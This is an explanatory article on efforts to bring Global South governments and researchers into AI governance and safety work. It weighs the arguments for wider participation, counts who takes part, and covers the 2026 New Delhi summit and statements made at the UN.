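# Calls to bring Global South voices into AI governance and safety work

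## Who is calling for wider participation, and what they ask for

AI governance covers the laws, standards, treaties and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI, though people in the field disagree about which harms count. Both fields have focused mostly on the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China, which are home to the leading AI companies or to influential regulators. Since about 2022, community organisers, researchers and think tanks have argued that governments and researchers from the rest of the world should also take part.

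People calling for wider participation usually speak of the "Global South", a loose term for the countries of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and most of Asia and Oceania, which have less power in the world economy and in setting its rules. The term does not strictly follow latitude, since it includes India, which is north of the equator, and excludes Australia. Some authors prefer "Global Majority" for much the same countries and peoples, because it stresses that most of humanity lives there. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, add a history of economic marginalisation and racial classification to the definition. "Low- or middle-income country" (LMIC) is a narrower term, based on income, that overlaps with the Global South but does not match it exactly. "Middle power" usually means a country other than the US and China with some economic or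 diplomatic weight, but authors disagree on whether it includes India, Brazil and South Africa or only rich states.

These groups have no settled membership, which affects even simple factual claims. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) counts Singapore, one of the world's richest countries, as part of the Global South. *A new writing series* (Okolo, 2025) places Southeast Asia in the Global Majority, yet describes India as the first Global Majority country to launch an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Singapore, which is in Southeast Asia, already had one when India launched its institute in January 2025.

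### The default the calls react to

Abungu and colleagues cited a September 2023 hiring round at Open Philanthropy, then by far the leading grantmaker for work on catastrophic AI risk, as a sign of the field's priorities. They wrote in a footnote that the funder preferred specialists in the US, the EU, the UK and China for governance posts. The advertisement partly supports this. It gave those four, and no other country, as examples of specialisations that interested Open Philanthropy, but the list was described as non-exhaustive and also included international AI governance, law and the internal policies of AI companies. Government experience in the US, UK or EU was a bonus, and the funder was willing to consider candidates abroad.

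Career advice also focused on a few places. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social impact, told readers in 2023 that much of its guide to AI governance dealt with US policy, and named the UK, the EU and China as other places where useful work might arise. It focused on the US because the US government has authority over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and over key parts of the chip supply chain. That is a fair reason for anyone worried about frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time), and even Abungu and colleagues call the neglect of other countries understandable.

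Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. In a 2026 hiring notice, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, it sought generalists, US policy specialists, a China specialist and an information security specialist for its AI governance team, which had directed over $140 million in 2025. The notice omits the EU and UK specialisms listed in 2023, leaving the US and China as the only named jurisdictions. A separate new team works only on US policy, and in *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, Coefficient Giving promises each grantmaker tens of millions of dollars a year to allocate.

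Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* is an appeal from the head of its AI governance team. His list of gaps begins with policy work "in many important but currently neglected countries". He blames most of the gaps on a shortage of promising applications. He does not name the countries, and they are not necessarily poor.

Some funding has been available to groups in the Global South, but on terms that put new organisations at a disadvantage. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, was open to applicants from any country and listed international governance among its six subjects. It excluded work that lacked major relevance to global catastrophic risk, and it favoured applicants with a track record and ties to an established institution. First grants typically ran from $200,000 to $2 million a year, and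 organisations without charitable status under US law faced extra checks.

80,000 Hours still focuses on the United States and China. Its *AI policy in the US government* calls the federal government probably the most consequential AI regulator in the world, and warns that most federal jobs require US citizenship. It also has a guide to China, *China-related AI safety and governance*. For people elsewhere, *Two ways non-U.S. folks can contribute to AI going well* recommends technical research on governance questions, which is possible almost anywhere, and work on national policy. For instance, a country might permit everyday uses of AI but ban frontier development, and a state with no frontier companies would lose little by doing so. The piece concedes that Brazil cannot regulate the American AI industry.

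### Whom the calls address

The calls for change differ most in their audience. Some writers ask the governments of rich countries to admit more states to summits and standard-setting and to help those states build up regulators. Others ask the AI safety community, meaning its funders, research groups and volunteer organisers, to hire more widely and do more field-building (recruiting, training and connecting newcomers) outside the usual cities. Organisers in Nigeria and Latin America have posted several of these requests on the community's forums. A third group urges Global South governments to treat advanced AI as their own concern.

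*Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, published in January 2025 shortly before the AI summit in Paris, appeals to rich governments. Podar, Baffour and colleagues wrote it for the youth advocacy group Encode. Nine of the eleven contributors came from eight Global South countries (Bangladesh, Ghana, India, Kenya, Lebanon, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan) and two from the United States. The paper sets five objectives, each with a timetable, and leaves recommendations for Global South governments to a later report.

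| Objective | First step | Next steps |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety institutes in the Global South | Feasibility study within six months | Plan and funding proposals within a year, groundwork by two years |
| A global moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons | Technical workshop within four months | Technical report within a year |
| Responsible use of AI for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals | Working group within three months | Draft guidelines within six months, pilot tests within a year |
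| Protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Task force on human rights impact assessments within three months | Findings within a year |
| Less language and cultural bias in AI systems | Design of "stress tests" within three months | Simulations over the next six months, results within a year |

Relatively few of Podar and colleagues' proposals concern who attends meetings. They suggest that summit hosts consult absent governments afterwards, invite their comments on the resolutions and take agenda items from them. They would also have the network of AI safety institutes hold parallel consultations at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. More concretely, they ask northern institutes to share safety evaluations with Global South governments before companies deploy a system there. They also want fellowships for southern researchers and policymakers at the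 northern institutes, and joint emergency protocols for AI failures.

Other recommendations fit poorly with the aim of wider participation. Northern military and AI safety experts would act out scenarios of autonomous weapons in southern conflicts, and northern regulators would test their rules against "simulated Global South scenarios", although they could consult regulators who work in the Global South. The calls to action also do not name the government or institute that should start each piece of work, which makes it hard to hold anyone to the deadlines.

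*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by 25 researchers and practitioners, is written mainly for African institutions. It starts from the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey that found evidence of any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in 11 of 41 African countries. Only Kenya had evidence of activity in all three categories: government frameworks, government actions and the work of non-state groups. The survey's data end in November 2023, before the African Union published its continental AI strategy, so the current count is probably higher.

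Segun and colleagues propose five measures and describe the outcome they want from each:

- **A human rights basis for AI governance.** Laws and accountability mechanisms would protect the people most exposed to social and economic harm, and affected communities would have a say in how institutions use AI.
- **An African AI Safety Institute.** It would test locally developed models, study regional risks and carry African priorities into international talks. It would also need to secure advanced computing power to evaluate frontier models, on a continent with less than 1% of the world's supercomputers.
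- **Public AI literacy.** Online courses, school curricula and media campaigns would help people from schoolchildren to policymakers recognise AI risks, including generated misinformation.
- **An early warning system.** Software and local observers would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation in real time, with benchmarks (standard tests of performance) in more than 25 African languages.
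- **An annual African Union forum on AI safety and security.** With a mandate of at least ten years, it would publish a yearly report, draft model regulations and bargain collectively with global technology companies.

African governments, universities and donors could begin most of this plan without an invitation from anyone, which sets it apart from Encode's. The forum has some basis in existing policy, since the African Union's strategy already calls for an annual conference on the subject. The institute would be harder to set up, as Segun and colleagues name neither a host country nor a budget for it.

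In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) make an economic case against the view of some governments that safety rules slow growth. They cite a 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies, which cost the country around 2.4% of its annual GDP, and argue that more capable AI could make such attacks more frequent. They also put the cost of cybercrime to African nations in 2021 at 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, but African output is trillions of dollars a year, so that sum is well under 1%. They ask Global Majority governments to build their own expertise in AI safety and security and to take part in multilateral governance, and they saw India's February 2026 summit as an opportunity to press for both.

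The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published a series on the subject in February 2025. Okolo introduced the series, and six contributors covered five regions. Grace Chege wrote about openly available AI models in Africa, Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon about Southeast Asia's small role in global safety discussions, and Maia Levy-Daniel about governance in Latin America. Ben Kereopa-Yorke wrote about Oceania from an Indigenous perspective, and Craig Ramlal wrote about the Caribbean, where no country outside the Latin part of the region had yet published a national AI strategy.

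Okolo asks governments, research organisations and companies to study how AI systems fail in Global Majority settings, and she wants researchers to develop safety frameworks that draw on more than Western traditions of thought. To the American bar exam, on which developers often report a model's performance, she would add the West African school-leaving certificate, Brazil's national high school exam and Thailand's medical licensing exam. She calls on governments, philanthropists and large technology companies to fund local datasets and models. She also wants discussion to move out of forums open only to a few mostly rich countries, and she includes the AI safety summits among them.

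These texts are less independent than their number suggests, because several share authors. Sumaya Nur Adan co-wrote the 2023 paper on Global South countries, the African agenda, and the Brookings commentary on innovation. Cecil Abungu and Joanna Wiaterek each contributed to two of the three.

### What they mean by safety

The authors also differ on what "safety" should cover. Abungu and colleagues consider only AI that could seriously damage human wellbeing on a global scale, though they grant that local harms matter. Okolo objects to that emphasis, arguing that safety discussions have focused on "speculative existential risks" (dangers to the survival of humanity) at the expense of harms that people already suffer. Podar and colleagues include issues ranging from autonomous weapons to language bias. Segun and colleagues try to cover the whole range. They use the categories of the *International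 AI Safety Report 2025* (malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk) and include election deepfakes, lost call-centre jobs and electronic waste under them.

The difference affects which work gets funded and what meetings cover. A benchmark built on Brazilian school exams, or a detector of disinformation in Oromo, would probably have failed the catastrophic-risk test in Coefficient Giving's call for proposals, whatever the applicant's nationality. Safety organisations could hire much more widely and still fund little of what Okolo or Segun and colleagues propose. A meeting with more Global South governments may spend less time on catastrophic risk. Wiaterek and colleagues observe that the declaration from the 2025 AI summit in Kigali stressed AI's potential to aid development and gave comparatively little attention to systemic risk.

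People calling for wider participation use reasoning and historical precedent to argue that it would improve governance. They use counts and observation of who takes part to indicate the extent to which countries are missing now, and first-hand reports from people building careers and communities outside the main AI countries to describe what keeps people out.

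## The arguments for and against including more countries

Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* set out much of the debate in 2023, shortly before the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit. She wrote for officials in developed countries and began with why they might prefer exclusive forums, bodies limited to a few, mostly rich, countries. Her examples were the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, although the last had India, Brazil and Senegal among its 29 members.

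A small group of similar countries can reach consensus faster, and extra parties can prolong or derail the talks. Most of the risk also comes from the few countries that host leading AI companies, so agreement among them may be enough for now. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, 101 of the 109 most important machine learning models came from the US, Western Europe or China, and only two came from the Global South, both from Egypt. Finally, rules that start in a small group can spread. Many countries copied the EU's data protection law, and a plan for a global minimum tax that began in the OECD and G20 grew to include more than 130 countries.

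Adan accepts these reasons have merit, but thinks officials undervalue five reasons to include more countries. AI capabilities will spread as development gets cheaper, so a lasting regime will eventually need many more countries. Governments that join early are more likely to stay committed, and they can object to a proposal before it becomes hard to change. Rivals may engage with the Global South if Western countries neglect it, and China had already announced an AI study group within the BRICS alliance. Southern countries also have expertise, for instance from labelling data and dealing with AI problems that are rarer in rich countries. Finally, AI products affect people everywhere, so it is unfair to exclude most of the world from decisions about them.

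Some of these goals do not require more countries to take part in negotiations. Officials could get much of the expertise by hiring or consulting people. The argument about rival coalitions concerns Western influence, and a southern government might welcome two coalitions competing for its support. The fairness argument would hold even if inclusion made agreements slower and no more effective. Defenders of small forums also expect the rules to spread eventually, so the main practical dispute is about when to include more countries. Adan cites the failure of two treaties as evidence that early exclusion causes trouble later.

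### Did exclusion sink earlier treaties?

The Multilateral Agreement on Investment would have set international rules for foreign investment. OECD members began negotiating it in 1995 and may have left out poorer countries on purpose. Global Policy Forum, in an account hostile to the treaty, wrote that the US saw the OECD as a "safe" place to negotiate because only rich countries belonged to it.

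However, the talks collapsed from within. Jackson (1999), in *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment*, a briefing for the US Congress, wrote that intense opposition from non-governmental organisations led ministers to postpone the talks in April 1998. France, an OECD member, withdrew that October. Neumayer (1999), in *Multilateral agreement on investment*, also wrote that civil society played an important role, and added that the negotiating governments disagreed with each other on many points. A wider forum might have done no better. The G8 Research Group noted that the 29 OECD members held about 90% of the world's stock of foreign direct investment, and expected consensus to be even harder to reach among the 132 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO).

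The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) does not fit Adan's argument well either. Mexico and Morocco helped negotiate it alongside richer countries. It needed six ratifications to take effect, but only Japan ratified it. The European Parliament rejected it in 2012 after large protests in Europe.

In both cases a few governments negotiated in secret and then met resistance at home. That is a good reason to involve parliaments and the public early, but weak evidence for inviting more states. Adan wrote cautiously that the treaties "seemingly faltered" because of exclusion. Excluded governments may well have resented the talks, but there is little sign that this decided the outcome.

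### When one country's failure is enough

Adan's claim that a regime will eventually need many countries is stronger, though it depends on the risk. Her example is biological design tools, which could help someone make a biological weapon and need relatively little computing power to build. If one country fails to stop a developer from publishing such a tool, people anywhere can use it. Podar and colleagues add that companies could exploit gaps between national rules.

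An example with invented numbers shows how much the type of risk matters. Suppose each country independently has a probability p of failing to prevent a dangerous release. The chance of at least one failure among n countries is then 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, that chance is about 5% for 5 countries and 63% for 100.

If the five leading AI countries signed an agreement that removed their own risk completely, the other 95 countries would still leave a 62% chance of at least one failure. A looser agreement that cut the risk to 0.1% in each of the 100 countries would lower that chance to about 10%.

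If only a few countries can cause the harm, however, including the others would achieve almost nothing until capabilities spread. For example, if the five developer countries have a 1% risk each and the other 95 have a 0.001% risk each, the total is about 5% with or without the 95.

Real failures are not independent, and a country that signs an agreement may not enforce it. But the distinction is still useful. Training frontier models is currently close to the concentrated case. Biological design tools are closer to the case where one failure is enough, as are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

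### What Global South countries could influence

In a December 2023 paper, Abungu and colleagues argue that some Global South countries could affect catastrophic risk even if the leading AI companies stay elsewhere. The paper is about AI that outperforms the best humans at demanding tasks, can make and carry out plans, and has strategic awareness. They think Global South countries could host the computers that train such systems, supply human feedback for training, modify open-weight models and shape international rules.

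**Hosting.** They took 10 megawatts as the minimum size for a data centre that could train the most capable models, and cited an estimate that only 325 to 1,400 sites worldwide were that large. They argued that many sites in the Global South probably qualified. Their evidence for Amazon's South African data centre was weak. It was a dedicated 10-megawatt solar farm, and a solar farm's peak output is a poor guide to the size of the site it supplies. India was a better example because it had a government supercomputer ranked 75th in the world, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for over a gigawatt of data-centre capacity there within ten years.

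The 10-megawatt threshold is far out of date, since the largest AI data centres now draw around a gigawatt, a hundred times as much. According to CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery*, Africa has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity, and most of South Asia, Southeast Asia and Latin America depends on infrastructure elsewhere. India could still gain influence if companies concentrate their planned capacity there and use it for training. It would then be worth adopting the measures Abungu and colleagues suggest, such as mandatory reporting of large training runs and random inspections. Most other southern countries are unlikely to gain much influence this way.

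Developers often train AI models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which workers compare answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Workers in Kenya did some of the labelling behind AI models, for which the contractor Sama reportedly paid them around $13 to $16 a day. Abungu and colleagues propose higher minimum wages and taxes for this work, partly because more expensive feedback would make highly capable AI harder to build. They concede that the leading companies might simply pay more.

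Better pay would be good for the workers, but the plan could backfire as a safety measure. Abungu and colleagues themselves call RLHF arguably the best way yet found to align models with human values, and a tax would encourage developers to use less of it or to hire elsewhere. In 2023, developers could already replace some human feedback with feedback from other AI models. They now also train models heavily on tasks that software can check, such as mathematics and coding. Companies with closed models may also be able to train directly on feedback from their users, according to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026). Developers still use human judgement, but the countries that supply cheap labelling have little leverage over those building the most advanced models.

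The part of the argument about open-weight models has held up best. Abungu and colleagues noted that a technique called QLoRA had cut the memory needed to fine-tune (further train) a 65-billion-parameter model from over 780 gigabytes to 48, which fits on a single chip. They worried that developers in countries such as India and Singapore could turn a released model into a more dangerous one, perhaps by accident.

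In 2023 the supply of open models depended largely on Meta. Chinese developers have since taken over, and they made every 2026 model in the timeline of key releases in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (October 2026). The US debated a ban on open models in 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

The gap between open-weight and closed models is now a matter of months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Other measures give a longer lag:

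| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General capability, 3 December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

The averages come from the research group Epoch AI, which also published Barry's cybersecurity estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The longer lag on private tests in *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public scores may overstate the abilities of open-weight models. Companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which these estimates don't capture.

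Even a lag of eight or ten months gives governments little time to prepare before anyone can download a model with a new capability. However, modifying the best models takes more hardware than it did in 2023. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so modifying it would take around 800 gigabytes of memory at QLoRA's ratio of memory to parameters. That requires several high-end chips, which a company in Bangalore or Boston could rent. Countries in the Global South matter mainly because a failure could happen almost anywhere. The most important decision is still whether to release the weights, and the company that makes it is usually in China or the US.

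On international rules, Abungu and colleagues cite the 2015 Paris climate talks as a precedent. India argued there that rich countries should make the deepest emissions cuts because they had caused most of the problem and could best afford to act. The resulting agreement calls on developed countries to lead with absolute cuts across their economies, and only encourages developing countries to move towards the same goal.

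Their other main case is drug patents. A 1990s trade agreement required WTO members to protect patents, including those on medicines, for at least 20 years. During the HIV/AIDS epidemic, African and other developing countries argued that public health should come first. In 2001 WTO members confirmed that a government could license other companies to make a patented drug without the owner's consent, and in 2003 they allowed countries without enough manufacturing capacity to import drugs made under these licenses.

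Southern coalitions can change global rules, but in these cases they had leverage that they lack over frontier AI. India was the world's third-largest carbon emitter, and some developing countries could make generic drugs. The coalitions also used their influence to win looser obligations. Abungu and colleagues recognise the danger that governments will come to see highly capable AI as essential for development and push for weaker safety rules. They want to include these governments early and inform them about the risks, but someone who prefers small forums could cite the same history as a reason to limit the first talks to a few countries.

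### Why southern governments might care

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) wrote *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. The paper examines how advanced AI could affect these countries. The researchers expected AI to outperform humans at many economically useful tasks within five to ten years. Unlike Abungu's earlier paper, this one excludes Singapore from the Global South.

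They describe six risks:

- AI could replace the cheap labour on which many southern economies rely, and companies could move offshored work back to rich countries.
- Armed conflict could become more destructive, particularly if foreign powers that already supply drones to warring groups also supply AI weapons.
- Repressive governments could automate surveillance and censorship in countries where courts and civil society are often too weak to stop them.
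- AI systems could manipulate people, who tend to trust AI more in countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa than in rich countries.
- Systems trained mostly on Western data and values could push other cultures further aside.
- Misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals at odds with human values, could kill very many people or even cause human extinction.

The evidence is uneven. The economic argument is based on a well-known feature of these countries' trade, while the argument about manipulation relies on studies of a different problem, education and misinformation. The risk of extinction is no greater for the Global South than for the North, though Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues consider it especially unjust for people to die from a technology that mainly benefits others.

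They doubt that domestic rules can do much, because people could get around a national block with a VPN. So they want governments to act while companies are still developing the technology, by appointing expert study groups, writing policies on highly capable AI and forming coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments. They say little about why those companies and governments would listen.

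### The case against trying to steer the US and China

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Leicht criticises AI safety advocates for treating middle powers mainly as a way to influence AI development in the US and China.

His main example of failure is the EU's AI Act. He considers its code of practice on safety effective, but expects that a company facing a seriously burdensome rule would get the US government to help it escape. He also thinks the US would never let the UN or a treaty dictate its AI policy. In his view, such efforts worked better when mid-level officials handled technology regulation quietly, and AI is now too politically important for that. The only serious plan he has found for forcing the US to change course comes from the advocacy groups Conjecture and ControlAI, who propose that middle powers threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure.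 He thinks no group of governments would stay united behind it.

Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm, because American safety advocates have to defend themselves against the charge of importing European rules. In middle powers, advocates lose credibility with officials, even on other subjects, when they ask a government to use its limited influence on a global mission, or hesitate to support domestic computing projects because they might add another competitor to the AI race. The attempt also uses up scarce staff and money.

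He would rather see them help governments cope with AI that others build. They could strengthen defences against misuse and plan for the possibility that income moves from local workers to American companies that the government cannot tax. They could also work on national AI strategies, which he thinks would reduce the risk of conflict. He believes this would make the world safer even if it reduced these governments' immediate interest in safety regulation.

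Leicht is probably right that most countries cannot force the US or China to change how it develops AI. His case is weaker for the EU, because the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, after he wrote. He also concedes that countries important to the chip supply chain have leverage, although he calls using it economically suicidal. His objection is to pressure on developers, so it does not rule out wider agreements on risks such as biological design tools, where a country's main task is to control what happens on its own territory.

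Leicht's examples come mostly from Europe, and he has rich countries in mind when he describes middle powers as targets for criminals or potential funders of new defensive technology. Anthonio Oladimeji, who works on AI governance in Nigeria, thinks Leicht is largely right that appealing to national interest is the way to reach governments. He reports that Nigerian officials respond to worries about economic sovereignty far more than to talk of existential risk. But he argues that Nigeria has a more basic problem than the countries Leicht discusses, because it must first gain a place in the discussions before others set the rules. He also argues that Nigeria need not choose between national and global goals, since an official who understands AI risks can both protect Nigerians and contribute more to international talks.

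Oladimeji's reply shows that Leicht's advice assumes money, expertise and institutions that many countries lack. It does not answer Leicht's doubt about whether the forums have any power over American or Chinese companies. If the EU struggles to influence those companies, Nigeria will struggle more, so the pessimistic half of Leicht's argument applies even more strongly to poorer countries.

His positive advice is harder to apply across the Global South. A report from Fudan University stresses that these countries differ widely in computing power, research, capital, skills and regulation. India or Brazil could follow much of his programme with their own resources, while a low-income country might need outside funding and training to begin. The African safety institute and early warning system that Segun and colleagues propose would fit his emphasis on resilience well, but they would need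 funding.

### Catastrophic risk as a Northern priority

Leicht wants advocates to serve national interests because he thinks that would work better. Others, including Okolo in her Brookings introduction, object to the emphasis on catastrophic risk itself. Okolo and Raji argue more broadly that Western-led governance frameworks sideline the priorities of the Global Majority. On this view, inviting more countries to a meeting about catastrophic risk could recruit them to an agenda that richer countries have already chosen.

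The criticism has some merit. Abungu and colleagues want people to persuade southern policymakers that highly capable AI poses a significant risk and that they should back efforts to prevent a catastrophe. This leaves those policymakers little say in defining the problem. It also means asking them to spend time on an uncertain danger when, as Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues acknowledge, poverty and conflict already take up much of their attention and resources.

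But a risk that Northern researchers described first can still be a concern for the South. If advanced AI caused a global catastrophe, people in Lagos would have no more protection than people in London, and probably less. The CIGI paper is also evidence that some researchers with ties to the Global South take the danger to their own countries seriously. A sceptic could reply that the paper is weak evidence of what southern governments or the public want, because its authors include researchers at Cambridge and Harvard and a Canadian think tank published it.

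The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Five of the six risks in the CIGI paper concern jobs, war, repression, manipulation and culture, and Okolo could accept most of those as extensions of existing harms. The main disagreement is about how much time and money should go to the sixth.

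## What the record of participation shows

The best-known figures on who takes part come from the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert advisory body. The experts chose seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN and checked which of its 193 member states had joined each one. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none. The initiatives were:

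- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI Safety Summit (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration, from the second summit (2024)

A country generally had to endorse a document individually to count as a party to it. Belonging to the EU or the African Union was not enough.

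The figure of seven countries means little. Because the sample includes a G7 statement, no country outside the G7 could have joined everything. The 118 are more informative, and almost all of them are in three of the UN's regional groups:

| UN regional group | Members | Joined none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
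| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

The sample leaves out regional agreements and the UN's own work, including two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024. It therefore measures access to invitation-only summits and groups with limited membership, which is fair if governments settled the early principles there. According to draft slides on the website of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the 118 countries left out included nine of the top 60 AI nations. The other 51 had joined at least one initiative, so most of the countries left out had little AI activity of their own.

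### Where AI policies come from

Two think tanks, New America in the US and the Igarapé Institute in Brazil, reviewed nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023. Two-thirds came from the US, Europe or China, and 7% came from Latin America and Africa, according to a co-author's article in Tech Policy Press.

The Igarapé Institute's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Efforts in the Global South* (2024) lists 473 documents, of which 207 came from Europe, 26 from Latin America and 11 from Africa. Singapore alone had 19. The researchers relied mainly on existing collections, such as those of the OECD and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and added what they found through searches and news reports. That method probably favours countries that publish in English or report to the OECD. The count also treats a company's ethics principles the same as a national law, and only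 295 of the 473 documents came from government agencies.

The total depends heavily on the search. The Igarapé Institute's larger database, *Governance Gaps* (2025), covers 734 documents up to 2024. It has 199 from 2022 and 2023, while the institute's earlier dataset had 39 from those years. But the regional pattern hardly changed. Latin America, the Caribbean and sub-Saharan Africa produced 60 of the 734 documents, or about 8%.

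The institute also reports that the Global South's share of new documents rose from 20% in 2017 to 38% in 2024, but it counts China, Singapore and the Gulf states as part of the Global South. Of the 77 documents from 2024, two came from sub-Saharan Africa and one from South Asia.

The UN's and the institute's counts do not measure influence. A government can sign a text that others wrote, and a long list of policies may change very little. Only 24 of the 734 documents are laws or binding agreements. Peru had one of the three comprehensive AI laws in force by January 2025, and the EU and China had the other two.

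Influence also depends on being able to do the work between meetings. An expert interviewed for Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* said that people with time and resources had dominated past standard-setting, which tended to exclude experts from the Global South. A delegation without technical staff gains less from a seat, a problem that people working on AI governance in Nigeria also report.

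### The New Delhi summit

In February 2026, India hosted the fourth AI summit, the first held in the Global South. The summit is a partial test of what happens when more countries join. Policy Circle's *AI Impact Summit 2026 puts deployment ahead of slogans* reports official figures showing that 118 countries attended, coincidentally the same number that had joined none of the UN's seven initiatives. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives a figure of 600,000 participants, but also reports criticism that companies had captured the event and that organisers had physically excluded civil society. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

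Early reports, including Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), put the number of signatories to the New Delhi Declaration at 88. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) breaks this down into 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). A later list from India's Ministry of External Affairs also includes Colombia, which brings the total to 90 countries, including the US and China, plus the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

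Ninety countries endorsed this declaration, more than the 75 that had joined at least one of the UN's seven initiatives. Twelve African countries signed, and only six African countries had joined any of the earlier initiatives, so at least six of the African signatories were new. The other 42 African countries, including Nigeria and South Africa, did not sign, and neither did Pakistan or Argentina. Under the UN trade classification that the Igarapé Institute uses, 47 of the 90 countries, including China, are in the Global South, which is about half. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* reported a much higher share, 75%, and put the Global North's share at 35%.

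The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) commits its signatories to almost nothing. They "take note" of three voluntary initiatives: a charter on spreading access to AI resources, a platform for sharing successful uses of AI, and a network of scientific institutions. The text does not use the word "risk", though a short passage on security recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI.

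African and Indian researchers credited the summit with broader participation but little else. Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town, welcomed the more representative group of signatories but called the commitments "minimal and operationally thin". It also regretted that middle powers formed no new coalition, and saw no plan for closing the gaps in infrastructure, computing power and funding. CCG Delhi, an Indian research centre, argues in *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* that successive summits gave civil society and researchers more chances to take part, which helped bring sovereignty and equity into the discussion, but that these groups still had limited power to shape the agenda.

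The declarations from the smaller summits at Bletchley and Seoul were also voluntary, so the number of countries does not explain the weak text. But the earlier summits did produce more. Britain announced its AI safety institute at Bletchley, and in Seoul ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes in a network. This lends some support to the view that small groups get more done, although Britain and South Korea also wanted different things from their summits than India did.

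### What governments asked for at the UN

Every member state can attend the UN's discussions on AI governance without needing an invitation. The UN's advisory body on AI recommended a regular policy dialogue and an independent scientific panel, and the General Assembly created both in August 2025. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in May 2027.

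In *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), DFRLab expected a defining debate at the Geneva meeting over whether global norms should be voluntary, binding or a mixture. Governments have not settled that debate. In September, Türkiye's president was still urging them to move faster towards a UN convention on AI.

The panel has 40 members. Under the resolution that created it, no more than two can share a nationality or an employer, so the US and China can together supply at most four. Membership is thus spread much more evenly across countries than AI research is. However, members serve as individual experts, so a member from Kenya does not speak for the Kenyan government, and the panel assesses evidence but does not make rules. Barbados was due to host the panel's second in-person meeting in November 2026.

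Bangladesh's foreign minister said that 128 delegations raised AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to a Reuters report that Dunya News published as *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from 11 governments. Most of the developing countries among them wanted a say in the rules, help building AI capacity, or both.

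Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every state should have the chance to shape the rules. South Africa asked for an African role in setting them and linked this to the continent's critical minerals. The Democratic Republic of Congo similarly pointed to its cobalt, and backed the Global Dialogue and a proposed fund for building capacity. Bangladesh wanted technology transfer, training and affordable access.

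The minerals might give such countries the leverage that Leicht doubts they have. But neither government threatened to withhold them, and South Africa mainly wanted more processing and technological development on the continent.

These governments disagreed about how much to worry. Nigeria's vice president, delivering the president's speech, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Argentina promised not to regulate pre-emptively and to limit the liability of companies that operate AI agents. India defended each country's right to develop its own models and deploy them according to national priorities.

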